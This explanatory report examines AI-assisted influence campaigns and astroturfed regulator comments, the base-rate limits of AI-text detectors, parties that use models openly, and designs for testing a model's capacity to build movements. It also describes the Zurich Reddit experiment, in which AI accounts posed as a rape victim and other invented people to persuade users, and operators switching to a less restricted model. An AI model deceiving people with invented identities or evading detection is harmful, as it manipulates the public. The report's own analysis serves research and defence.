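If the descriptions are accurate, the campaigns had different aims in Hong Kong and Taiwan. Vanderbilt mentions suppressing dissent, which had already led to mass street protests in Hong Kong in 2019. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026), which covers an analysis by the Taiwanese research group Doublethink Lab, describes an intention to fracture Taiwanese society. Neither aim requires creating a new movement. As with the Chinese and Gulf monitoring tools that AI companies uncovered, the customer seems to want to locate discontent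 mainly to control or aggravate it.

### Letters to regulators

Most of the covert campaigns in this and the previous section failed to find an audience. A letter to a public agency already has one, because officials have to receive it and perhaps a dozen of them will make the decision.

In June 2025, the board of Southern California's air regulator considered rules that would have put fees on gas heaters to encourage people to buy electric ones. It received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, while most items on its agenda draw fewer than ten comments. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, which republishes a *Los Angeles Times* investigation, traced the emails to CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" platform for grassroots campaigns. The board rejected the rules seven to five.

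Matt Klink, the consultant who hired CiviClick, said in a sponsored article that it had made "the ultimate difference". Agency insiders also thought the emails had influenced the board. But a federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances in court, and almost 40 local governments opposed the rules. About 250 people joined the board meeting, and many of the opponents were worried about the cost. One changed vote would have produced a tie, so the emails or any of these other pressures could have been decisive.

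Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that agency staff contacted 172 people whose names were on the emails to check whether they had sent them. Five answered. Two had sent their messages and three knew nothing about them. If those five were typical, 60% of the messages, or 12,000, would be false. But with so few replies, the margin of error runs from about 15% to 95%. The 167 people who didn't answer may also differ from the five who did, since people who are angry to find their name on a letter might be especially likely to reply. The check is therefore good evidence that some of the messages were false, but it provides almost no evidence of how many.

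CiviClick says it contacted more than half a million people from its database of advocates. If that is true and every email was genuine, about 4% of them responded. That rate is possible for people who had already joined a list of advocates, but it would not explain the three people who knew nothing about the emails, or the email that thanked the agency's director for opposing a rule his staff had written.

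AI's role in the campaign is even less certain. The *Los Angeles Times* article says it is unclear how the campaign used AI, although the headline calls the comments "AI-generated". CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, later told Takemura that the company had not used AI in this campaign, but confirmed that it offers clients AI tools for personalizing messages. A Sierra Club campaigner doesn't believe the denial. Until an investigator sees the company's records, this is a case of suspected astroturfing by a firm that sells AI, and it may not have involved a language model.

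Similar cases have appeared elsewhere. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the supposed senders had never written to them. CiviClick had worked on that campaign too. In the San Francisco Bay Area, ten people told the *San Francisco Chronicle* that they had not sent the comments submitted under their names in a campaign run by the firm Speak4. SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) describes a wider pattern of seemingly fake comments against renewable energy.

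*Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that a software firm that uses AI sent at least 85 letters to the Bay Area's air regulator about a rule on gas water heaters. The Bay Area Council, a business group, had paid the firm, and Chevron gave the council about $150,000 in the same quarter that the council campaigned on the issue. The regulator's staff recommended a one-year delay. The council did not answer questions about what Chevron's money was for, so the payment shows a common interest but doesn't prove that Chevron paid for the letters.

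These campaigns probably drew on a real grievance. Replacing a gas heater can be expensive, and people came to the Southern California meeting to say so. The AFL-CIO also organized people from the top down around a real need. But unlike the older people in its groups, who knew they were members, the three Los Angeles residents did not know they were being counted as supporters. If agencies respond by making comments harder to submit, for example through the secure portal that the Southern California regulator is considering, a genuine group of bus riders will face the same obstacle.

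Some businesses hire willing people instead. In *Paid actors, AI writing*, Tani (2026) reports on "ghost creators", whose nearly identical videos attack Democrats and reach millions of viewers. The performers are real people who agreed to appear, much like the actors who supported Entergy's gas plant, but a series of such videos can still create synthetic consensus. The videos have reached a far larger audience than most of the operations that AI companies exposed, possibly because their makers need viewers to make money. For the same reason, the makers have little reason to look for a latent grievance when anger at the other party already attracts viewers.

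| Case | Whose names or faces appeared | What AI did |
|---|---|---|
| Southern California heater rules | Two people confirmed their emails and three disowned theirs | Unclear; CiviClick denies using it |
| Bay Area comments through Speak4 | Ten people disowned theirs | Unclear; Speak4 advertises AI |
| North Carolina pipeline | Supposed senders disowned emails to two commissioners | Unclear |
| Ghost creators' videos | Paid actors who agreed to appear | Helped with the writing |

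### Counting AI posts across a platform

Individual cases can't show how common AI-made campaigns are, because investigators find the careless ones first. Before the 2024 US election, Linvill's team at Clemson found a network of automated accounts on X. The accounts replied to political posts, and also to posts about sports to look more natural. Axios' *AI is already making it easier to spread election lies* (2024) reports that the operators switched from ChatGPT to Dolphin, a less restricted model. The accounts got little engagement. DW's *AI-driven bot network tried to help Trump win US election* (2024) reports that another researcher, Elise Thomas, found a pro-Trump network she called "big, but crude".

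In *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2025) estimated how common AI-generated material was by running detectors on 24.7 million posts about the 2024 election, from July through September of that year. They trained RoBERTa, a small language model, to tell human posts from 2020 apart from imitations by four newer models. It flagged 1.37% of the 2024 posts as AI-generated. They used GPT-4o to check the images, and it flagged 12.33% of them.

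About 3% of the users who shared AI text accounted for 80% of it. The most influential sharers were more likely to lean right, pay for X and behave like automated accounts. But the study counts all AI content, including joke pictures and posts tidied up by ChatGPT, and doesn't estimate how many of the posts belonged to covert campaigns.

In *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, Grimme (2026) looked specifically for campaigns. Grimme used GPT to write messages, mixed them into streams of real posts and tested several detectors on the mixture. RoBERTa performed best. The method then combines the detector's results by user, topic and period, so that a burst of suspicious messages on one subject stands out even if no single message is conclusive. It recovered the campaigns that Grimme had planted. On real posts from the 2024 election, it detected increasing amounts of AI-generated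 content and coordinated activity.

The planted campaigns are a fair test of the method because Grimme knew the right answer, which nobody knows for the real posts. The increase is somewhat more convincing than any single count, since a detector that always made the same share of mistakes would not show growth where there was none. But that share may change as an election approaches, because more people post slogans and prepared statements, which a detector could confuse with a model's writing. Coordinated activity can also be open, as when party volunteers all share the same message on the day of a debate.

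Investigators can instead look for coordination without determining who or what wrote the text. *Manufactured debate* (Wackenreuther, Katzlinger et al., 2026) examined at least 17.5 million comments on the Instagram and Facebook accounts of European public broadcasters and found that Iran attracted more coordinated fake activity than any other topic. This approach doesn't depend on an AI detector, but it can't show how much AI contributed.

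### When most alarms are false

A detector can do very well in a test and still be wrong about most of the posts it flags on a real platform. Chen, Ye and colleagues tested their detector on equal numbers of human and AI posts, and it had an F1 score of 0.96, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of flagged posts that are AI-generated with the share of AI-generated posts that the detector flags. Human posts vastly outnumber AI posts on X, so even if a detector wrongly flags only a small share of human posts, its false flags can outnumber its correct ones.

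Let *p* be the true share of AI posts, *s* the share of AI posts that the detector catches, and *f* the share of human posts that it wrongly flags. Then

*share flagged = s × p + f × (1 − p)*

Suppose the detector catches 96% of AI posts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. If it flags 1.37% of all posts, the true share is

*p = (0.0137 − 0.01) ÷ (0.96 − 0.01) ≈ 0.0039*

or about 0.4%, and nearly three quarters of the flagged posts are human. If the detector never flagged a human post, the true share would be about 1.4%. If it wrongly flagged 1.37% of human posts, the result would be the same on a platform with no AI posts at all. The true share could also be higher than 1.4%, because the detector trained on one kind of imitation and could miss others. An estimate of 1.37% is therefore useful mainly as evidence that easily recognizable AI text was rare in late summer 2024.

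Campaigns are probably much rarer than AI posts, which makes the problem worse. If ten of 10,000 groups of accounts are AI-run campaigns, a detector that catches nine of them and wrongly flags 2% of the genuine groups will raise about 209 alarms, of which about 200 are false. If 1,000 of the groups were campaigns, about 83% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. Investigators need to know roughly how common campaigns are to judge how likely an alarm is to be correct, but that is what they are trying to find out.

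One remedy is to run the detector on text that people wrote before modern chatbots existed. *Estimating the Prevalence of Generative AI Use in Medical School Application Essays* did this with GPTZero, a commercial detector. GPTZero rated 12.3% of essays from 2023–2024 as more likely AI than human, but it rated 2.7% of essays from two years earlier the same way, so about 27 of every 123 essays it flagged in the later year were probably false alarms. Researchers could do the same with election posts from 2020, although people also write differently from one election to the next.

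Combining many messages helps too. *Lost in Transformation*, an earlier study from the University of Münster, where Grimme works, found that even an unreliable detector can reveal a campaign that spreads a lot of artificial text at once. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 2% of human posts. Among 100 human posts on one topic in one hour, it will flag two on average, and ten or more only about once in 29,000 such hours. Ten flags in an hour would therefore deserve a closer look. But someone who monitors a million combinations of topic and hour should expect about 34 such false alarms, and a campaign that posts only twice a day would never trigger an alarm.

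That calculation also assumes that the detector's mistakes are independent, and in politics they often aren't, because members of a real campaign may all use the same tool. If a riders' association asks ChatGPT for a sample letter and 80 riders post it in one evening to get their bus back, the detector will correctly flag 80 AI-written messages on one topic. An investigator who called this a fake campaign would be wrongly accusing 80 real people.

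People also tend to see bots where there are none. After strikes on data centers owned by the Russian technology company Yandex, viral posts claimed that Russian bots supporting the German party AfD, the British party Reform UK and Trump's MAGA movement had fallen silent. Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* found no notable decline. Such claims make real supporters easier to dismiss, as in the dispute over American data centers.

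Researchers can partly avoid the problem by tracking a story instead of its authors. *Generative propaganda* describes DC Weekly, a website that a Russian operation disguised as an American news outlet and filled with other outlets' articles, many rewritten by AI. These articles made the site look real enough to help spread more than a dozen invented stories, mostly about corruption in Ukraine, including one that President Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts. Whether real people came to talk about Zelenskyy as corrupt matters more than whether AI wrote a particular post about the yachts.

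*State-sponsored agenda setting* measured this kind of talk in a random sample of 40,000 posts that mentioned Zelenskyy between July 2023 and the end of 2024. GPT-4o mini labeled each post, and two people checked 299 of the labels. When the model labeled a post as implying corruption, it was right 87% of the time, but it found only 58% of such posts. Readers can use these published error rates to correct the count. If the model flagged 1,000 posts, about 870 would actually imply corruption, and it would have missed about 630 others. A researcher could track a complaint about buses in the same way before and after a campaign, but would still need to compare the town with similar ones to tell whether the campaign had caused the change.

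## Parties and consultations that use language models openly

Some parties and public bodies disclose how they use language models, and a few publish their code and data. They collect complaints, use a model to sort them and act on some of the results, which makes them the closest legitimate parallel to a movement built from what a model finds in public text.

### Team Mirai's open manifesto

Takahiro Anno, a software engineer and science fiction writer, ran for governor of Tokyo as an independent in 2024. Schneier on Security's *Rewiring Democracy Now* (2026) reports that an AI avatar trained on his manifesto answered 8,600 questions from voters during a 17-day livestream. He came fifth out of 56 candidates. In May 2025 he founded a party, Team Mirai, which contested the election for the upper house of Japan's parliament two months later.

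Team Mirai let voters suggest changes to its manifesto while chatting with an AI. *Team MIRAI 2025 Various Data* (Nishio, 2025), by an engineer who analyzed the party's data, compares the results with Anno's 2024 campaign, when supporters made proposals on GitHub, a site for programmers. Anno's team adopted 85 of the 104 proposals made that year. In 2025 voters made 8,559, and the party adopted or drew on about 254 in its policies. Proposals grew about 80-fold while the number used only tripled, so the share used fell from 82% to 3%. Anno was better known by then, which probably explains some of the growth. But the chat did more to help people write proposals than to help the policy team decide on them. The counts also don't show how much the manifesto changed, since an adopted proposal could be anything from a new policy to a clearer sentence.

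Shortly after the election, Nishio tried something closer to a search for grievances by having GPT-4o read 9,688 proposals and extract the problems that each writer seemed to have in mind (*Regular Hearing AI Development*, 2025). It found 18,967 problems, for a total of $32. The party's software for sorting opinions then extracted 21,348 items from those results, so the number of "problems" depends partly on how finely the software splits the text.

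Nishio argues in *Policy Pullic Utilization Project* (2025) that the AI should have asked people about their problems while talking to them. That seems right, because a proposal contains the remedy someone wants but may leave out the problem behind it. For example, a shift worker may propose cheaper taxis because there is no evening bus, and a good interviewer could find that out.

Team Mirai has an AI Interviewer that asks voters about their experiences. People have spent about 8,000 hours with it since 2025, according to *Japan's Team Mirai Uses Tech to Bolster Democracy, Not Undermine It* (2026), a sympathetic Schneier on Security article based on an interview with Anno. The interviews could uncover grievances that nobody has voiced in public, but the party does not seem to have published any found this way. People who choose to talk to a party of engineers are also unlikely to be typical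 of the country.

### From one seat to eleven

Asia Times gives the votes for 2026, and Nishio those for 2025.

| Election | Votes | Share | Seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper house, July 2025 | 1.52 million | 2.6% | 1 |
| Lower house, February 2026 | 3.97 million | 6.9% | 11 |

Very few of these voters could have helped write the program. Before the 2026 election, the party collected about 38,000 questions and 6,000 suggestions. Even if each had come from a different Team Mirai voter, those people would be about 1% of the party's voters. Videos reached far more people. In the 2025 campaign, the party's YouTube channel had 7.9 million views, while its question-answering AI had about 270,000. Some people may still have voted for Team Mirai because they liked the idea of a party that listens.

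A better explanation for Team Mirai's 2026 result is its position on the sales tax. Prices were rising, and parties from the Communists to the right-wing Sanseito promised to cut the tax on food. Chai and Crabtree (2026), in *The Untold Story of Japan's Election*, point out that Team Mirai was the only party to clearly reject a cut. Voters who worried about Japan's debt had no other party to vote for, while many parties divided everyone else's votes. Shimizu, in *A confidence vote that reshaped Japanese politics*, also credits this lone position, along with the party's calm tone.

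These voters, whom Chai and Crabtree call "politically homeless", come close to having a latent grievance, because many people shared their worry and no other party had organized around it. But the worry was not hidden, since 88% of 50 surveyed economists disagreed that removing the tax on food would benefit the economy, and anyone comparing the parties' promises could see that the other parties had not taken it up. According to Schneier on Security, Team Mirai reviewed dozens of public suggestions on the tax and kept its position, adding a child tax credit and lower social insurance contributions. A model may have helped the staff read those suggestions, but there is no evidence that it discovered the opportunity.

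The party also had advantages that a group of bus riders would lack. Anno had founded AI companies and was already known from the Tokyo race. The first seat brought in roughly $1 million in public funding, which he used to hire engineers. McCarthy and Zald would expect such resources to matter.

Japan's electoral system helped Team Mirai turn its votes into seats. Jiji Press' *Table of Seat Tallies in Japan Lower House Election (Final)* (2026) lists all 11 of the party's seats under proportional representation and none in the 289 single-seat constituencies. Two of the 11 came from luck, because the ruling party won so many constituencies that it ran out of candidates on its proportional lists. Asia News Network's *Japan’s ruling party cedes 14 Lower House seats to other parties* reports that two of its unfilled seats went to Team Mirai.

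Nobody can say how many votes the AI tools added, because the evidence comes from only one party and two national elections. A party that took Team Mirai's position on the tax without using AI would have been a useful comparison, but there wasn't one.

### A program for people who don't vote

Denmark's Synthetic Party gave a model a larger role and got much less support. The artists' collective Computer Lars launched it in May 2022 with MindFuture, a nonprofit foundation for art and technology. Its model generated a program from texts Danish fringe parties had published since 1970. According to The Local's *Could next party in Danish parliament be led by AI?* (2022), the party wanted to reach the roughly 15% of Danes who had not voted in 2019, and believed they had abstained because no traditional party appealed to them.

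A chatbot called Leader Lars was the public face of Denmark's Synthetic Party, but the chatbot itself would not be on the ballot, according to Mezha.Media's *The Danish political party named Synthetic Party is led by artificial intelligence* (2022). The party needed about 20,000 signatures to stand in the November 2022 election, but it never reached the ballot. In October it had 12 signatures, according to ZME Science (2022), or 11, according to Dataconomy.

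The program was based on a doubtful guess that fringe parties' texts contained the views of non-voters. This is another case of selection bias, because people who found fringe parties and write manifestos are unusually interested in politics, and non-voters may be the group least like them. Many non-voters had presumably also had the chance to support some of these parties and did not.

The party's twelve signatures are weak evidence about what a language model can do. The party was partly an art project, used the technology of 2022 and had little organization to collect signatures, so even a good program might have failed.

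### Grouping people and grouping arguments

A simpler way to learn what non-activists think is to ask them to react to one another's statements in a public consultation. On Polis, an online consultation tool, participants write short statements and vote on other people's. The software then groups people who vote alike and highlights the statements that unite or divide the groups.

Suppose 1,000 residents of the bus town take part, and their votes form a group of 600 and a group of 400. In the larger group, 70% want the evening bus back, as do 65% in the smaller one. A second statement, that parking charges should pay for it, has the support of 95% of the larger group and 20% of the smaller. Overall support is

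*0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.65 = 0.68*

*0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.65*

An ordinary poll would show two almost equally popular ideas, while Polis would show an organizer that the first could unite the town and the second would split it.

Talk to the City groups arguments instead of people. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) describes its use in a project that built on vTaiwan, a Taiwanese system for public consultation. A language model summarized the main points of the discussions and clustered similar ones, and Talk to the City then drew a map that placed arguments with similar meanings close together. Participants don't have to vote, so the tool can handle letters or interviews. But a large cluster shows only that many comments made a point, not that many people did, because one resident could have written 50 of them.

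Both tools need somebody to raise a complaint first. Polis can then show that one person's statement has wide support, so it is the more promising tool for finding a latent grievance. But it has trouble with very large collections. When Nishio loaded about 20,000 items from Team Mirai's proposals, Polis returned an error, and a run with only a tenth of them had not finished after an hour.

### The Habermas Machine

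*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tests a system, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, that writes a statement for a group to endorse. The members of the group, usually five people, each write a short opinion in private. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each person would rank them. The system then runs a simulated election using the predicted rankings. Participants rank the top statements and criticize the winner, and the system writes a revised version.

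In 75 groups, one extra member acted as a human mediator and earned a bonus for each winning statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators had some training but were not professionals, so the result does not show that the machine would beat an experienced mediator.

Tessler and colleagues also measured agreement within each group by subtracting the smaller side's share from the larger side's. Agreement rose by about eight percentage points on average. In a group of five, one person who joins the larger side raises the figure by 40 points, so the average gain equals about one such switch in every five discussions. Agreement didn't change when people only read and rated one another's opinions.

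The researchers then recruited 200 people representative of the UK population for three weekly sessions. Agreement rose again. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country went from 39% to 51%, but views on Brexit didn't change.

The same team ran that replication. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, discuss what it would take to use such a system in public decisions. No other team seems to have published a replication or a trial in a real public decision.

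A statement that everyone can accept may be a poor start for a movement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes critics' objections that aiming for consensus distorts deliberation and that such tools can take the politics out of political problems. Movements usually need someone to blame, and a statement that satisfies both the riders and the council probably won't bring many people to a meeting. The participants also never talk to each other, as *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes, so they don't form the friendships that McAdam found important.

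### Which parts people did

| Ability | Team Mirai | Synthetic Party | Habermas Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a grievance | Voters sent in proposals, and a model sorted them | Artists decided that non-voters felt unrepresented | A model drafted questions, and researchers vetted them |
| Framing | People, with suggestions from voters | A model drew up the program | A model wrote statements for all sides to accept |
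| Planning a campaign | People | People | Not tested |
| Getting people to act | Mostly people, with videos and an app for volunteers | 11 or 12 signatures | Not tested |
| Keeping people organized | People, with an app for volunteers | A small group of artists | Not tested |

Team Mirai has the best evidence of continued participation. The encyclopedia article *Team Mirai* says the party had 2,600 members in February 2026, and Schneier on Security reports that its volunteer app recorded about 100,000 actions a day before the election. If only members had used the app, they would have averaged about 38 actions a day each, so either many other supporters took part or most of the actions were very small. The app rewards volunteers like a game does, and nothing in the article suggests that a language model runs it.

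### Where listening becomes manipulation

Looking for unvoiced complaints is an ordinary part of organizing. A union organizer who asks workers what worries them is not manipulating them, even if a language model takes the notes. It matters more whether people know who is asking, have agreed to how their answers will be used, and can influence what happens next.

Disclosure can be incomplete even in an open project. Chai and Crabtree report that after Team Mirai released the code of its Claude-based chatbot, critics found a list of terms on which it would not answer in detail. Publishing the code let outsiders find the list, whereas nobody has been able to check CiviClick's account of its emails to the air regulator. But few voters read code, and a chatbot could tell them when it won't discuss a subject in detail.

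Consent is harder to judge. People who sent proposals to Team Mirai knew they were addressing a party, but Nishio also analyzed posts on X for its public relations team, and those posts weren't addressed to anyone in particular. Counting common criticisms in them seems harmless enough, since parties have long followed criticism in newspapers. Sorting named people by what upsets them, as the operation linked to the Iranian exile group did, is much harder to defend.

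A press release, Hakuhodo's *博報堂、生成AIで自治体の政策検討を支援* (2026), describes AI-generated residents that the advertising company is using in a consultation on public buildings in the town of Samukawa. They are meant to represent people who rarely answer surveys or attend meetings, and Hakuhodo says they don't recreate real individuals. Using simulations instead of people avoids some privacy problems, but simulations can't object if the company has misunderstood the residents they represent. The project's workshops with real residents are important because they give people a chance to correct such mistakes.

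An AI interviewer can also change the opinions it collects. Schneier on Security says Team Mirai's interviewer may challenge a voter's thinking, and the persuasion experiments suggest that a single conversation can change an opinion. If the interviewer argues even a little, the party will record some of its own views as the public's. The party could check for this by having the interviewer only listen in a random half of conversations and comparing the answers from the two halves.

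The operator of the Habermas Machine could influence a group without arguing. Tessler and colleagues point out that changing the rule for counting the predicted rankings could give minorities more weight. They present this as a transparent way to choose between ideas of fairness, but a secret change could give a misleading picture of agreement among real people. *Agora* (2026) cites a related concern about Polis, that using models to summarize public input gives too much power to whoever interprets it.

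Whether members can change the program is probably the best test, though it is difficult to apply from outside. A taxi firm could set up a riders' association, disclose its funding and run an excellent AI interviewer, but it could hardly let the members vote to demand the return of the evening bus, which would compete with its taxis. Team Mirai's 3% adoption rate doesn't show whether it passes the test, because a manifesto that included all 8,559 proposals would be incoherent. Voters can see whether and how the party uses their suggestions, which is more than most parties offer. A case where voters forced the leaders to adopt something the leaders disliked would be stronger evidence, but no published example seems to exist.

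## How to test for the ability without supplying it

The most convincing test of whether a model can start a movement would be to let it try. Researchers would pick a real town, have the model look for a grievance that nobody had organized around, then carry out its plan and count how many people turned up. If it worked, the researchers would have deceived the town and produced a campaign plan that others could copy.

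Residents might fall out with their neighbors or risk their jobs over an experiment they never agreed to join. Searching for a grievance could do harm even if the campaign failed, because a government could use the same method to find unhappy people before they organize. The Chinese and Gulf monitoring tools described earlier seem to have had that purpose.

A safer test may measure the wrong ability. For example, a model might plan very well for an invented town whose residents all say what they think, but be useless in a real town where some people keep their views to themselves.

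### Comparing the designs

| Design | What it could show | Main risk | Why it might mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tests of each ability | Which abilities a model has | Somebody could combine the parts | Passing every part doesn't mean a model can run a campaign |
| Backtest on past events | Whether a model finds grievances in old text | A working method for finding dissent | The model may already know the outcome |
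| Panel of people who agree to take part | Whether people accept a frame or take a small step | Participants may keep false beliefs | Volunteers know that somebody is studying them |
| Closed simulation | Whether a model can adapt a plan when opponents respond | A tool for rehearsing real campaigns | Simulated people may not behave like real ones |
| Expert grading of plans that nobody carries out | Whether organizers find the plans workable | The plans could leak | Experts may misjudge what works |
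| Teams with and without a model | Uplift | Participants learn to run campaigns | Volunteers on a short task are not a real organization |

Testing the abilities separately is the easiest way to avoid producing a working campaign. One team could test whether a model finds grievances in text from 30 years ago, and another whether it can plan a campaign for an invented town. Neither would produce a plan for a real, current grievance. But neither would learn whether the model can combine the two steps, for example whether it would detect an error in its reading of the grievance halfway through planning.

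Panels are the usual way to test framing and small actions. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reported that Google DeepMind had developed manipulation tests with human participants, and Google DeepMind (2026) describes one such design. The researchers ask participants about their attitudes, then randomly assign them to a model explicitly told to steer them, a model given no such instruction, or a comparison without AI. Afterward they measure attitudes again, test behavior and debrief everyone. The study covers both how well manipulation works and how often a model attempts it. The two can differ a lot, since a model could be good at deceiving people but almost never do it unless a user asks.

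A closed simulation lets a model run a campaign from start to finish without affecting real people. But a simulator accurate enough to predict real persuasion would be more dangerous, because operators could use it to rehearse real campaigns. Olejnik and colleagues don't claim that level of accuracy for IO Factory.

Experienced organizers could also grade plans without anyone carrying them out. They would judge whether a group could follow each plan with the money and members it has, without knowing whether a model or a person wrote it. Organizers may be poor at predicting what will work, so researchers could test them by including disguised plans from old campaigns. If the graders can't tell the campaigns that succeeded from the ones that collapsed, researchers would have little reason to trust their grades of the model's plans.

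OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines uplift for biological and chemical weapons by comparing the help a model gives a novice with what the tools available in 2021 could provide. To measure uplift for political movements, researchers could randomly give half the teams in a study access to a model, have every team plan a campaign for the same invented town, and ask experts to grade the plans.

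Such a study would have to be large. Suppose grades run from 0 to 100 with a standard deviation of 15 points between teams, and the model improves a plan by 10 points. A common rule of thumb gives the number of teams needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement:

*n ≈ 16 × (15 ÷ 10)² = 36*

With three people per team, the study would need 216 participants, each for long enough to plan a campaign.

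Keeping people organized takes too long to test in a laboratory, but a field trial may not need secrecy. Researchers could find 100 tenants' or riders' associations that want help, give a random half of them a model for a year, and compare attendance at the end. Everyone would know about the model, and the members would choose the cause. The trial would provide evidence about the ability researchers have studied least, though it couldn't show whether a model can start a movement, because the associations already exist.

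### A backtest with numbers

In a backtest, a model makes predictions from text written before some past date, and researchers compare them with what happened next. Suppose researchers collect 200 pairs of a region and an issue, such as bus cuts in one county or water charges in another. In ten of these cases, a protest followed within a year. The model estimates the probability of a protest for each pair.

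Researchers can score the estimates with the *Brier score*, which is the mean squared error of the probabilities. A protest counts as 1 and no protest as 0, so a perfect forecaster scores 0. Someone who knows only that 5% of such pairs lead to protest can give 5% every time and score

*(10 × 0.95² + 190 × 0.05²) ÷ 200 = 0.0475*

This score looks close to perfect only because protests are rare. Even a forecaster who gave every pair a probability of zero would score 0.05.

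Now suppose the model gives 40% to 20 of the pairs, which include eight of the ten that led to protest, and 1% to the other 180. Its score is

*(8 × 0.6² + 12 × 0.4² + 2 × 0.99² + 178 × 0.01²) ÷ 200 ≈ 0.034*

The model's squared error is about 29% lower than the error from always answering 5%. Twenty randomly chosen pairs would include one protest on average, so the model must have learned something that separates these pairs from the rest.

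However, the model may have learned nothing about hidden grievances, because it could also improve its score by predicting more protests where there were protests recently. A simple rule could do this by giving 30% to the 20 pairs with the most protests in earlier years and 2% to the others. If the first group includes six of the ten new protests, the rule scores about 0.041, achieving half of the model's improvement over always answering 5%. Only the other half would be evidence that reading the text helped.

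Ten protests are also too few for a precise result. If the model's top 20 pairs had included five protests instead of eight, it would have scored 0.046, barely better than the constant 5%. Researchers would need several hundred more pairs, preferably from different years and countries, to learn how large the advantage is.

Even a large, repeated success would not show that the model can find a latent grievance. The researchers chose the 200 issues, and people may have been complaining publicly about some of them for years. A model could also identify a latent grievance but lose points because no protest followed, as might happen in Granovetter's second crowd.

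A better test would have the model choose the issues. Researchers could give it a region's public text and ask for ten complaints that residents share but nobody has organized around, then ask a local reporter for ten more. They would remove any complaint that already had a campaign, add ten plausible ones that neither had suggested, and ask residents about all of them in a new survey. If residents shared six of the model's complaints, six of the reporter's and five of the added ones, the model would have shown almost no skill. Registering the model's list before the survey would prevent the results from influencing it.

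This test could produce a surveillance tool as a by-product. A method that finds grievances in text from 2015 can also search current posts, and a government could use it to decide whom to watch. Researchers could reduce the danger by studying whole regions instead of named people, avoiding countries that imprison critics, and keeping the best-performing method private. Some danger would remain, because publishing even a good score would show governments that such a method is possible.

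### A secret experiment on Reddit

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million users, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich used AI-run accounts to reply to posts there without telling the forum's users, its moderators or Reddit.

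The draft paper *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) describes three kinds of replies. For some, the models received only the post. For others, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the person's past posts. The rest came from a model trained on earlier replies that had won deltas, so that it would match the forum's style.

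| Who or what wrote the reply | Share that won a delta | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Models with guessed personal details | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| Models with only the post | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| A model trained on the forum's style | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Human users | 3% | 2% to 3% |

The personal details made no detectable difference, which fits the other experiments on tailored messages. The gap between models and people looks very large, but it has several possible explanations.

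The researchers replied to 1,061 posts but left out the ones their authors later deleted, so the results cover only 478. If the three groups were about the same size, roughly 70 of those replies won a delta. Even if no reply to a deleted post would have won one, the rate would be 70 out of 1,061, or 6.6%, still more than twice the human rate. The deletions alone don't explain the result.

Lying may explain more of the models' success. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that the accounts posed as a rape victim, a domestic violence shelter worker and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. An honest user can't invent the experience that would best support an argument. The experiment didn't separate the effect of these invented lives from that of good writing, so we can't tell how well the models would have done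 without lying. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* adds that the researchers did not control for other bots and trolls on the forum.

The researchers gave a serious defense. Most persuasion studies pay people who know they are being observed, and the researchers argued in their draft that this may not reflect how people behave elsewhere. They chose a forum where people ask for opposing arguments, and a team member read every comment to check that it was not harmful. They told the moderators that disclosing the use of AI would have made the study unfeasible. They admitted breaking the forum's rule against AI comments and apologized, but said the subject was important enough to justify the violation, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

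Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the university's ethics committee had reviewed the project in April 2024 and called the study "exceptionally challenging". The committee advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. According to Pursuit, the committee had approved arguments based on values, and the team later switched to personalized replies without asking for a new review.

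The choice looks even worse because the researchers' instructions to the profiling model falsely stated that the users had given informed consent, as 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* found. In Coleman's *Secret AI experiment on Reddit accused of ethical violations*, Matt Hodgkinson of the Directory of Open Access Journals asked whether chatbots have better ethics than universities.

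The moderators learned of the experiment only after it had ended, and told the forum on April 26, 2025. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert of Cornell University worried that people would no longer trust that they were debating humans, and the forum depends on that trust. Reddit banned the accounts and said it was preparing formal legal demands.

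The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended publication, telling the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the findings would be disproportionate. As criticism grew, the researchers apologized again, decided not to publish and said they would stop using the data. The ethics committee plans stricter reviews and will consult online communities before researchers experiment on them.

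The harm also reached other researchers. In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (AI Incident Database, 2025), the Coalition for Independent Technology Research says that companies have used earlier scandals to justify restricting public-interest research.

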